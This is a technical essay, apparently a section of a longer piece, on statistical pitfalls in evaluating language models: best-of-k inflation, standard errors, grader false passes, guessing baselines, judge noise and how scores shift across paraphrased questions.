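### How the peak grows with k

On graded work, the expected gap grows with k even when the model and settings stay the same. If scores on an item follow a normal distribution, the best of three samples is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. The best of five is 1.16 above it, the best of ten 1.54, and the best of a hundred 2.51. For a model whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected gap is 8.5 points at k = 3, 15.4 at k = 10 and 25.1 at k = 100. Two evaluators who report gaps of 8 and 15 points may have measured the same model with different values of k.

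How fast the gap grows depends on the shape of the distribution. The table compares the normal distribution with a uniform one, where all scores between two limits are equally likely, and an exponential one, which has many low scores and a long tail of rare high ones.

| k | Normal | Uniform | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.42 | 1.93 |
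| 100 | 2.51 | 1.70 | 4.19 |

*Expected gap in standard deviations.*

The shapes give similar results up to about k = 5. By k = 100, the best uniform score has nearly reached its upper limit, while the best long-tailed score is still rising. Dividing each gap by the value expected from a normal distribution at the same k therefore makes gaps at different k comparable only if the scores are normal. An evaluator who has kept all the samples can instead recalculate both gaps at the same k, up to the smaller of the two sample sizes.

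The gap also grows in proportion to the standard deviation, so the best of k favours the noisier of two models with equal means. In a stability analysis, Xu and colleagues ran 11 models three times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher average score than Kimi K2.6 (0.57 against 0.52), but their best-of-three scores were almost equal (0.68 and 0.67). Kimi's scores varied more within a task, with an average standard deviation of 0.19 against Gemini's 0.11. Across all 11 models, the gap correlated with this standard deviation at r = 0.84, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the best of three overrates noisy models.

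Most of that correlation follows from arithmetic. For any three scores that aren't all equal, the best minus the mean is between 0.58 and 1.15 times their sample standard deviation, so a model whose scores vary more will nearly always have a larger gap. Whether the credit is undeserved depends on how the model is used. An engineer who can time three programs and keep the fastest, for example, gets the benefit of the best score.

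### How precise the mean is

A mean score is uncertain because the test might have contained other items, and because the model might have produced other outputs. Miller separates the two. An item's average over n samples equals its success probability p plus some random error, and the variance of that error is p(1 − p)/n. With N items drawn at random from a wider pool, the standard error of the mean (the typical distance between the estimate and the true value) is

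standard error = √[(variance of p between items + average of p(1 − p) / n) / N]

Suppose the evaluator draws 100 items from a pool in which a model has p = 0.9 on half the items and p = 0.1 on the other half. Every item's p is 0.4 away from the mean of 0.5, so the variance between items is 0.16. The variance within each item, p(1 − p), is 0.09. One sample per item gives a standard error of √(0.25/100), or 0.050. Ten samples per item reduce it only to √(0.169/100), or 0.041, and no number of samples per item can bring it below 0.040. With 200 items and one sample each, the standard error is 0.035. Doubling the items therefore reduces the standard error more than drawing ten samples per item does, and it takes 200 samples instead of 1,000.

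Ten samples on each of 100 items give 1,000 outputs. Treating these as independent would give a standard error of 0.016, which is far too small because outputs for the same item tend to succeed or fail together. The same applies to groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on the reading test DROP.

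All this assumes that the evaluator wants to measure performance on the wider pool. If only these 100 items matter, the variance between items no longer contributes to the standard error, which falls from 0.030 with one sample per item to 0.009 with ten. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) treat measuring performance on the pool and on a fixed set of items as separate goals in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. They add that more attempts cannot correct a set of tasks that doesn't represent the work of interest.

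Extra samples also help more when the evaluator compares two models on the same items. If the same items are hard for both models, an unlucky selection of items lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference. In the example above, if two models had identical success probabilities on every item, the standard error of their difference would be 0.042 with one sample per item and 0.013 with ten. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) analysed many model pairs and found that random variation in the outputs usually contributes more error to such comparisons than the choice of items. On the mathematics test MATH500, the standard error from the choice of items was typically less than half that from the outputs.

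### Why the gap needs several samples per item

With one sample per item, the best score and the average are the same. Estimating the gap at k takes at least k samples of each item, and preferably more. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) calculated the worst-case error of pass@k and settled on drawing at least two to four times k samples.

The table shows standard errors for the same item pool as before. The true gap at k = 5 is 0.205, the average of 0.31 on the hard items and 0.10 on the easy ones.

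| Items | Samples per item | Total samples | Standard error of the mean | Standard error of the gap at k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.050 | no estimate |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.035 | no estimate |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 0.042 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.041 | 0.021 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.030 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 0.041 | 0.016 |

An evaluator with a budget of 1,000 samples could draw five for each of 200 items or ten for each of 100. Both designs measure the gap equally well, but the 200-item design is clearly better for estimating the mean. So if new items are easy to find, the evaluator should add items rather than more samples per item once n is comfortably above k.

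With real data, the error bar on the average gap is the standard deviation of the per-item gaps divided by the square root of the number of items. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) uses this method for pass@k, and it carries over to the gap. The error bar covers both the variation between items and the sampling error within each item, because each item's estimated gap already contains that sampling error. Combining separate error bars for the peak and the mean as if they were independent would give the wrong answer, since both come from the same samples.

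Another option is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of items at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and records how much the score changes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a study of agents on business tasks, used this method for its mean scores and kept all 20 runs of a task together each time that task was drawn. Shuffling single runs across tasks would erase the differences between tasks, which the error bar has to account for.

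### How far a single run can mislead

Bjarnason and colleagues, at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, ran each of their three models with two harnesses and two temperatures, ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 agent runs. They note that most papers run each task only once. Depending on the configuration, the lowest and highest of the ten overall scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart. The standard deviation from run to run ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. (The standard deviation is the better number to quote, because the distance between lowest and highest, like the peak, grows with the number of runs.)

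At the median, if one agent is truly 2 points better than another and each runs once, the worse agent scores higher about 17% of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures are for the same 500 tasks and don't include the uncertainty about how the agents would do on other tasks.

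The run-to-run standard deviation also gives a rough estimate of the gap. Over a fixed set of N pass-or-fail items, the variance of a single run's score is the average of p(1 − p) divided by N. The average of p(1 − p) is the gap at k = 2, so multiplying the run-to-run variance by N gives that gap. With the second harness, DeepSWE-preview had a mean of 34.4% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which implies a gap at k = 2 of about 0.015² × 500, or 11 points. A standard deviation from ten runs is imprecise, so calculating the gap directly from each item's results is better when they are available. At k = 5 the directly measured gap was 18.5 points, and the agent solved only 15.5% of tasks in all five attempts. The largest gap at k = 5 in any configuration was 24.9 points, for Devstral-2.

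Scores on smaller tests vary more between runs. Liu and colleagues ran two of their agents three times each on the 32 tasks of *Accelerate Bench* and found standard deviations of 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Hy4-Preview. Part of this variation is noise in the grader, since timing the same programs again moved a score by about 1.5 points. The two agents scored 47.2% and 45.2% on their first runs. The difference between single runs of the two agents has a standard deviation of about 5 points, so a 2-point lead is very weak evidence that one agent is better.

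### Bayesian estimates

The usual error formula, p(1 − p)/n, is unreliable for small samples. If a model fails all ten attempts at an item, the observed success rate is zero and so is the estimated error, although p could easily be 0.05. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian estimates instead. These start from a prior, an assumption about p made before seeing the results, which by default treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After c successes in n attempts, the estimate of p becomes (c + 1)/(n + 2), and the method also gives a full probability distribution for p. For ten failures, the estimate is 1/12, and there is a 95% chance that p is below 0.24.

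With this prior and the same number of attempts for each model, ranking by the Bayesian estimate gives the same order as ranking by the mean. Hariri and colleagues argue that the Bayesian estimate should replace pass@k. They gave 11 models 80 attempts at each problem from four sets of mathematics contest problems, and measured how many attempts it took for a ranking to settle into its final order. On one set, the Bayesian ranking took about 44 attempts on average and the pass@k rankings about 70. On another, they took 27 and 49. On the remaining two, the pass@k rankings often never settled.

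This is good evidence that pass@k is noisy, especially when k is close to n. It is weaker evidence for abandoning the measure, because the reference order was the ranking by the mean after 80 attempts. Pass@k can rank models differently from the mean with any number of samples, so it may seem slow to match the reference order partly because it measures something else.

The Bayesian error also covers only the questions on the test. In the example with 100 items and ten samples each, it would be about 0.010, compared with 0.041 for the wider pool of questions.

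The default prior can badly distort the estimated gap. After ten failures, it implies a 48% chance of at least one success in the next ten attempts. An evaluator who used it to calculate the gap at k = 10 would report 0.39 for a model that had failed all ten attempts at every item. Hariri and colleagues also allow priors based on earlier results, such as those from an older version of the model. A prior under which many items are impossible would reduce the distortion.

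### What breaks independence

The formulas for pass@k and pass^k assume that attempts at an item are independent. Caches can break this assumption. Some services store a response and return it when the same prompt arrives again, so ten requests return ten copies of one sample and the gap comes out as zero. Reusing a random seed can have the same effect. A prompt cache is harmless, because it stores only the model's calculations on the prompt, and the software still draws new tokens each time. Caches in an agent's tools are harder to notice. If ten runs receive the same stored search results, one misleading page can make all ten fail, even though fresh searches would have produced a mixture of successes and failures.

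An agent's attempt may also start from whatever the previous one changed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes agents as calling tools, modifying state and adapting to intermediate results. Suppose an agent has p = 0.2 on an item, and its first correct program stays in a shared folder where all later runs find and copy it. Over ten runs, the average score would be 0.64 instead of 0.2. The chance of at least one success would still be 0.89, so the gap would shrink from 0.69 to 0.25 and the agent would look much more reliable than it is.

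Each run should start in a fresh copy of the environment with the agent's memory cleared. If the product will keep its memory between tasks, the evaluator can test it that way, but should then treat a whole sequence of attempts as one sample and repeat the sequence from the start. Two checks catch many mistakes. Later runs should succeed about as often as earlier ones, and long outputs at normal temperatures should rarely be identical.

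Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), whose paper shares the title *Beyond Pass@k* with Dragoi and colleagues' work, describe a cruder error. An evaluator runs an agent once but treats each unit test (a small check on part of a program) as a separate attempt in the pass@k formula. If the agent's program passes four of ten tests, the attempt has failed, but the formula gives a pass@5 of 1 − 6/252, or 0.976. A program that passes two of five tests has also failed, but it gets 1.000.

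In a simulation with three artificial agents and eight runs per task, this mistake produced pass@5 scores between 0.96 and 0.98. When the scores were calculated from whole runs, one agent scored 0.125 and the other two scored zero. The simulation shows how large the error can be, but not how common it is. Jiang and colleagues also gave a real agent one attempt at each of five SWE-bench Verified tasks. It passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but solved only one task.

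## Checking that the best output is really good

A success is evidence of ability only if the model didn't guess the answer and the grader didn't pass a wrong one. False successes distort the peak score far more than the mean. A grader that passes 2% of wrong outputs adds at most 2 points to the mean, however many samples the evaluator draws. But the peak counts an item as solved if any sample passes, so the chance of a false success grows with each extra sample. With this grader, a model that never answers correctly would score 18% on pass@10, 64% on pass@50 and 87% on pass@100.

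Those figures assume that false passes are equally likely on every item. If one item in 50 had a test that accepts anything and the other tests were perfect, the average error rate would still be 2%, but the model would score 2% at every k. Real graders fall between these two cases, so 64% is the worst case for pass@50 at that error rate.

When a grader rejects correct outputs at random, the mean falls but the peak hardly changes, as with random crashes. This can widen the gap between mean and peak on items the model can solve. False passes can also widen it, by raising the peak on items the model can't solve.

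### Lucky guesses

Blind guessing on four-option questions gives a pass@5 of 76% and a mean score of 25%. The gap of 51 points is close to the maximum of 53.5 at k = 5, so anyone who treats the gap as a measure of hidden ability would conclude that a blind guesser has a lot of it.

Questions without listed options have the same weakness if few answers are plausible. Dragoi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on probability problems from OMEGA, a collection of automatically generated mathematics problems. With 8,192 samples per problem, the model got every problem right at least once. But the correct answers in the test set took only 30 different values, and picking among them at random would give a 97% chance of hitting the correct one within 100 attempts. With 8,192 attempts per problem, random guessing would almost certainly have produced the same perfect score,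 so the score is no evidence of ability, though it doesn't prove that the model was guessing.

Dragoi and colleagues therefore looked at the reliability curve at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8. They compared the base model with five versions of it trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded outputs with correct final answers. The table gives their results for integration problems and for five types of OMEGA problem that differed from the training problems.

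| Model | Integration, at least 0.2 | Integration, at least 0.8 | OMEGA, at least 0.2 | OMEGA, at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.7% | 39.7% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 66.0% | 48.7% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| GSPO | 57.7% | 48.0% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| PPO | 60.0% | 55.7% | 22.7% | 13.7% |
| KL-Cov | 62.0% | 56.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 51.7% | 34.0% | 20.9% | 11.9% |

*Share of problems on which each model's success rate reached the threshold. The trained models are named after their training methods.*

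On OMEGA, the base model reached a success rate of 0.2 on about one problem in seven but 0.8 on only one in ninety. Every trained model reached 0.8 on more than half of the problems where it reached 0.2. The integration results are less one-sided, and GRPO-Unlikeliness did worse there than the base model at both thresholds.

A threshold excludes guessing only if it is above the guessing rate. With 30 equally likely answers, that rate is about 0.03, so a threshold of 0.2 is high enough. On four-option questions the rate is 0.25, so 0.2 is too low. Thresholds also discard genuine solutions that a model rarely finds, which are often the reason for drawing thousands of samples.

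### Wrong outputs that pass

The rarer a model's true successes are, the more likely it is that any given pass is false. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this from Bayes' theorem. If correct outputs always pass and wrong ones pass with probability f, then

share of passes that are false = (1 − p)f / [p + (1 − p)f]

With f = 0.02, about 2% of passes are false when p = 0.5, 15% when p = 0.1, and 66% when p = 0.01. The peak rises above the mean mainly because of items with a low p, where a pass is most likely to be false.

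For an item with p = 0.01 and f = 0.02, the grader will record at least one pass in 100 attempts 95% of the time, but the model will produce at least one correct output only 63% of the time. A user who keeps the first output that passes will get a correct one 32% of the time. More attempts can raise that last figure only to 34%, because that is the share of passing outputs that are correct. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) uses this ceiling to measure how much a checker can add to a model's accuracy.

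Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used the same argument against the then-popular hope that a weak model could match a strong one by trying again until its output passed. They drew at least 200 programs per task for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP, another set of short Python exercises. They used the original tests as the checker, then used much larger test suites, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, to determine which of the passing programs were correct. One program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

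The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. For some models that share was so large that even with unlimited attempts they could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. False passes also became more common as the number of attempts grew, because the models solved the easy tasks early and a pass on the remaining ones was more likely to be false. When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for a false pass at four times the reward for a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted.

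The models in those experiments are now old, but the ceiling applies to any model with an imperfect checker. Its height depends on the error rates, which later work has revised. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports an inspection of MBPP programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. Only about half of these programs were actually wrong, so the 2024 experiments may overstate the problem.

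Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed released HumanEval programs from 17 models and found that the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Iyengar calls this a replication of the earlier finding, but it looks like the opposite because the two papers measure different rates. For example, if a strong model is right 85% of the time and the tests pass 31% of its wrong programs, about 5% of its passing programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests pass 1.5% of its wrong programs, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong. The weak model's share is higher because it makes so many more errors.

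Iyengar's rate is more worrying for peak scores. Even a strong model fails on items that are too hard for it, and if a grader passes 31% of those failures, at least one of five failed attempts will be marked correct 84% of the time. Evaluators therefore need to remeasure a grader's errors whenever they test a new model.

The type of grader matters too. Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker on MATH-500 rejected 10.4% of correct answers but passed no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of correct answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones. At that rate, a model that got every answer wrong could still score up to 87% on pass@5. A strict grader is therefore safer than a lenient one for measuring peak scores.

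Even an output that deserves to pass the tests may not be good enough to use. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written patches without knowing where they came from. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had merged). Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem, but others were only badly written, so there were fewer false passes than rejections. METR also notes that human developers can usually respond to feedback, but the agents had no chance to.

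### Noisy scores on graded work

When a judge scores outputs on a scale, the one with the highest score is usually both better than average and overrated by the judge. Suppose a model writes ten essays on one topic. Their true quality has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the judge adds independent random errors with a standard deviation of 4. The variances add (9 + 16 = 25), so the scores have a standard deviation of 5. If everything is normally distributed, the highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring essay appears to be 7.7 points better than average.

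Quality accounts for 9/25 of the variance in scores, so on average only that fraction of the winner's lead reflects quality. The chosen essay's quality averages 2.8 points above the mean. The best of the ten essays averages 4.6 points above the mean, but the judge often picks a different one.

The overstatement grows as more essays are drawn. With 100, the top-scoring essay appears to be 12.5 points above the mean but is really 4.5 above. The mean isn't overstated this way, because the judge's random errors average out.

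### Five checks and their limits

The easiest check is to calculate what guessing would score. If each guess succeeds with probability g, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts is 1 − (1 − g)^k, which can be high. Answers in the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guesser would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. Blind guessing is too low a baseline when a model can eliminate some of the answers. A model that can rule out two of four options will get 97% on pass@5 by guessing between the other two. For a more realistic baseline, the evaluator can delete the question and show the model only the options, though this requires another round of samples. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (Cavalin, Sanctos et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which models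 answered a considerable number of questions correctly from the options alone.

Reading the rare correct answers takes longer but can show whether the model worked them out. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* for mathematics problems that their models solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer came with valid reasoning. For the version trained by reinforcement learning, the count was 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the counts were five of six for the base model, excluding one unclear case, and four of six for the trained one.

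The GSM8K result is good evidence that most of these rare successes weren't guesses, though six AIME problems are too few to support a firm conclusion. Guesswork almost never produces a program that passes every unit test, so Yue and colleagues didn't review programs in the same way. But a wrong program can pass without being a guess, as the one that mishandled decimals did. Reviewers can also miss errors, and so can automatic graders of the reasoning.

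A third check is to grade the winner again, which takes only one extra grading per item. The output wasn't selected for its new score, so that score isn't inflated by the luck that helped it win. In the essay example, a second, independent judgement would put the winner 2.8 points above the mean on average. But the selection effect returns if the evaluator rejects the winner and keeps moving to the next-best essay until the second judge likes one.

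Independent judgements are hard to get. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored emotional-support conversations on scales from 1 to 10. The noise was 0.095 between two runs of the same judge and 1.439 between different judges. A second run of the same judge will therefore mostly repeat the first run's errors.

Judges from different companies also share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading models from different providers when they chose the better of two responses. If errors in essay scores were equally correlated, a second judge would score the winner 4.8 points above the mean, which is still 2 points too high.

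Adding more judges helps less than it seems, because judges often make the same mistakes. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, had a model check each solution three times. If a single check passes 10% of wrong solutions and the checks are independent, all three will pass only 0.1% of them. But a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers that Iyengar analysed were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and found that their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent judges. Mixing different kinds of judge helps. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, adding five open-weight models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges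 from 1.9 to 3.8.

Evaluators can also require more than one pass per item, which needs no extra samples. With a false-pass rate of 2% and 50 attempts, a model that never solves the item will get at least one pass 64% of the time, at least two 26% of the time and at least three 8% of the time. But a model that truly solves an item 2% of the time loses just as much credit, because evaluators can't tell a real 2% success rate from a 2% false-pass rate by counting passes.

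The rule works better against guessing, because the evaluator knows how often a guesser would be right. On a four-option question, a guesser gets at least six out of ten right only 2% of the time, while a model with p = 0.7 does so 85% of the time. Cavalin and colleagues propose a much stricter test. They make 26 versions of a five-option question by shuffling the options, removing some, or replacing wrong ones with "none of the above". They count a model as knowing the answer only if it gets every version right. This practically rules out guessing, but a model with an independent 90% chance on each version would get all 26 right only 6% of the time.

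Auditing the grader takes the most work of any check, and it should cover both wrong outputs that pass and correct outputs that fail. Random rejections hardly affect the best score, but a test that rejects every valid solution makes an item look impossible however many samples the evaluator draws. METR's maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

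OpenAI found many more faults in a different test, SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks and five engineers had reviewed each of those. The engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken, and a separate review by AI agents and a researcher put the number at 200. Some tests required details that the instructions didn't mention, while others let incomplete fixes pass. The best model had scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the second review judged broken. The audit took more than 1,400 reviews and could still have missed faults in the tasks that the filter didn't flag.

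When k is large, confirming a peak score by auditing the grader takes a very large audit. If a grader correctly rejects 150 outputs that reviewers know to be wrong, its false-pass rate could still be as high as 2%, which is enough to give a model that never succeeds a pass@50 of 64%. To lower that worst-case pass@50 to 5%, the grader would have to reject about 3,000 wrong outputs without a single false pass. Reviewers can usually make better use of their time by reading the few outputs that passed.

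## Combining scores across different wordings of the same task

People phrase the same request in different ways, and a model may succeed with one phrasing and fail with another. A wording is one of several ways to phrase an item without changing its meaning. Tiny changes in wording can greatly affect accuracy, at least for older models. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's text-davinci-002 which of two words rhymes with a third. The model was right 8% of the time when a comma came before the two options and 85% of the time when a colon did.

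An evaluator who tests several wordings of each item and draws several samples for each wording gets nested data. The evaluator can average the scores or take the best one at either level, and the order of these steps changes the final score.

### One item with four wordings

Suppose an item has four wordings and the evaluator draws five samples from each.

| Wording | Successes in five | Mean | Best of five | Gap |
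|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 3.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.10 |

The average gap within wordings is 0.10. If the evaluator instead pools all 20 samples, the mean is still 0.65 but the best score is 1, so the gap is 0.35. The larger number of samples explains almost none of the increase, because five samples drawn at random from the 20 would include a success 99.9% of the time. The gap grows because pooling lets the successes on wordings 1 to 3 make up for the failures on wording 4.

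Combining the scores in a different order gives a different result. Averaging each wording's samples first gives 1.0 for the best wording and 0 for the worst. The best wording matches the best of all 20 samples here only because wordings 1 and 2 never failed. If each had succeeded four times out of five, the best wording would score 0.8, while the best sample would still score 1.

The evaluator can also split the variance of the 20 results into variance within wordings and variance between them. The total variance is 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.2275. The variance within a wording is its success rate times its failure rate. This is 0.24 for wording 3 and zero for the others, so the average is 0.06. The remaining 0.1675 is the variance between the four wording means. Wording therefore accounts for 74% of the variance and resampling for 26%.

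With so few samples, chance alone would produce some apparent effect of wording. If the 13 successes were distributed at random among the 20 samples, the wordings' share would still average 3/19, or 16%. The observed 74% is far above that, but a share of 20% or 25% would be very weak evidence that wording matters.

The split determines what a user gains by rephrasing a failed request. If the observed success rates are the true ones, a user who picks one wording at random and sends it five times has a 75% chance of at least one success and a 52% chance of five successes. A user who picks a wording at random each time has a 99.5% chance of at least one success and a 12% chance of five. For any item whose wordings differ in success probability, switching between them raises the chance of at least one success and lowers the chance of succeeding every time.

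### One best wording for the task or one for each item

The "best wording" for a whole test can mean two things. If every item uses the same instruction with different content filled in, the evaluator can find the single instruction with the highest average score, or take the best wording for each item separately and average those scores. The per-item score can never be lower, because the best wording for each item does at least as well on that item as the best single instruction. If a model solves only the first of two items with one instruction and only the second with another, the best single instruction scores 0.5 and the per-item best scores 1.

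Counting an item as solved if any wording succeeds can give a much higher score than the best single wording, even when wording has no effect. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success on every item under every wording, and is tested with ten wordings on 100 items, with one sample each. On average, the best single wording will score about 58%, while 99.9% of the items will be solved under at least one wording.

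A developer can choose the best single instruction once and use it for every item. Using the best wording for each item requires a way to tell which output is right, as with any best-of-k score. Mizrahi and colleagues could report the best single instruction because they reworded instructions for whole tasks. Most of the other studies in this section reworded individual questions, so the third paraphrase of one question has nothing in common with the third paraphrase of another, and of the two scores only the per-item best is meaningful.

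### The combined performance score

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that different users need different scores. They used GPT-3.5 to write more than 200 versions of the instruction for each of 25 tasks on average, removed the faulty ones by hand, and tested up to 16 open models on 100 questions per version. They propose four measures:

- The *maximum performance* is the accuracy of the best wording, for a developer who will build one fixed instruction into a product.
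- The *average performance* is the mean accuracy over all wordings, which they think model developers should report as standard.
- The *saturation* is 1 − (maximum − average), so it is 1 minus the gap, with wordings in place of samples.
- The *combined performance score* is the saturation times the maximum, for choosing a model for many applications or for a chatbot.

On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7b tied for the highest maximum performance at 0.74, but its average was only 0.17. Its saturation is therefore 0.43 and its combined score is 0.32.

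The combined score can fall when a model's score on its best wording rises. With the average fixed at 0.5, a maximum of 0.75 gives a saturation of 0.75 and a combined score of 0.563. Raising the maximum to 0.90 lowers the saturation to 0.60 and the combined score to 0.540. Writing M for the maximum and A for the average, the combined score is M(1 + A − M), which peaks at M = (1 + A)/2, or 0.75 when A is 0.5, and falls as M rises further. At that average, a model with a perfect score on its best wording gets a combined score of 0.5, the same as a model that scores 50% on every wording.

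It is hard to see who would want this. A developer who can fix the instruction would much rather have a maximum of 0.90 than 0.75, and people who write their own requests get 50% on average either way. The combined score also doesn't consistently penalise variation, since it rises as the maximum goes from 0.5 to 0.75. So it wouldn't suit someone who objects to the variation itself, for instance because people with an unusual way of writing get worse answers.

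The combined score can even rank a model below another that does no better on any wording. Suppose a model averages 0.5 across ten wordings and scores 0.75 on its best one. If its score on that wording rises to 0.90 and the other nine stay the same, the average rises to 0.515, but the combined score falls from 0.563 to 0.554. Reporting the maximum and the average separately avoids this problem and takes little extra space.

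The highest score among many wordings also tends to overstate that wording's true accuracy, because it partly reflects luck. If 240 wordings all had a true accuracy of 50% and the evaluator tested each on its own 100 random questions, the best one would score about 64%. Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to confirm the chosen wording on new questions, just as evaluators should grade a winning essay twice.

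### How often success depends on the wording

Two papers from the University of Maryland measured how much models' success varies across paraphrases of the same question. In the earlier one, *Same Question, Different Answers* (July 2026), Faghih, Cheng and colleagues tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions. They used GPT-4.1-mini to rewrite each question, changing either its structure (such as the order of clauses) or its tone (such as formal, casual or polite). They discarded any version that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining version asked for exactly the same thing as the original, and a separate language model checked that the two implied each other.

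At temperature zero, the models' average accuracy on the paraphrases was usually within five points of their accuracy on the original wording, but requiring success on every wording changed the score much more.

| Test | Original wording | Average over wordings | Every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 25.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% |
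| GSM8K (school word problems) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 70.0% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 84.6% |

*Accuracy of GPT-4.1.*

An average score can stay the same even when the results on many individual questions change. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 1.7B got 16.9% right both on the original wording and by majority vote across the wordings, because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others. For 23% of the questions, the vote and the original answer fell into different categories (correct, incorrect or not attempted).

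The October paper by Faghih and colleagues covered six tests and up to 21 models per test. It used stricter checks on the paraphrases and kept only questions with at least five valid wordings. The table shows the result for the median model on each test.

| Test | Solved under every wording | Under some | Under none |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.5% | 6.0% | 93.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 18.5% | 55.0% | 23.4% |
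| GSM8K | 77.8% | 19.7% | 2.2% |
| MATH-500 | 68.9% | 23.6% | 6.6% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 46.1% | 37.0% | 12.8% |
| BFCL (tool calls) | 58.2% | 23.5% | 15.9% |

*Each figure is a separate median, so rows need not add up to 100%.*

On TruthfulQA, the outcome of more than half the questions depended on the wording. For 15% of the questions, the benchmark's own wording gave the opposite result from most of the other wordings, so an error analysis based on that wording alone would often mislead.

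The share of questions solved under at least one wording needs the same caution as any peak score. In the July paper, Faghih and colleagues argue that one correct answer is strong evidence of knowledge, because a model is very unlikely to guess the right city or number from thousands of possibilities. That is reasonable for the paper's open-ended questions, but not for MMLU, which has four options per question. A model that guessed at random, independently for each of seven wordings, would get at least one right on 87% of the questions, about the same as the median model.

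Most of the models in these two papers are small or date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current flagship models. Larger models were usually more reliable than smaller ones in the same family. Moving up one size raised the share of GSM8K problems solved under every wording from 68% to 81% on average.

Reasoning at length before answering helped the six Qwen3 models on GSM8K. On MMLU, it reduced their average accuracy from 70.1% to 67.1% and the share of questions they solved under every wording from 51.6% to 40.6%. But the share they solved under at least one wording rose from 86.3% to 89.5%, so an evaluator who looked only at the best wording for each question would have seen an improvement.

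### When near-tied models swap ranks

The October paper reports that 62 of 118 near-tied pairs of models (53%) swap ranks when a model must succeed on all five wordings instead of at least one. This is the source of the "about half" figure given earlier.

Even a tiny difference between two reliability curves can produce a swap, so the 53% is unsurprising by itself. The size of the swaps is more informative. In 11 pairs, each model led the other by more than two points on one of the scores, and in eight of those pairs both leads were statistically significant.

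The largest swap was on MMLU, between two versions of the same small model, Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B. Although their average scores were within 0.1 points of each other, Llama-3 was 10.0 points ahead on succeeding with all five wordings and 9.3 points behind on succeeding with at least one. Swaps this large are uncommon, but the averages would not help someone choose between these two models.

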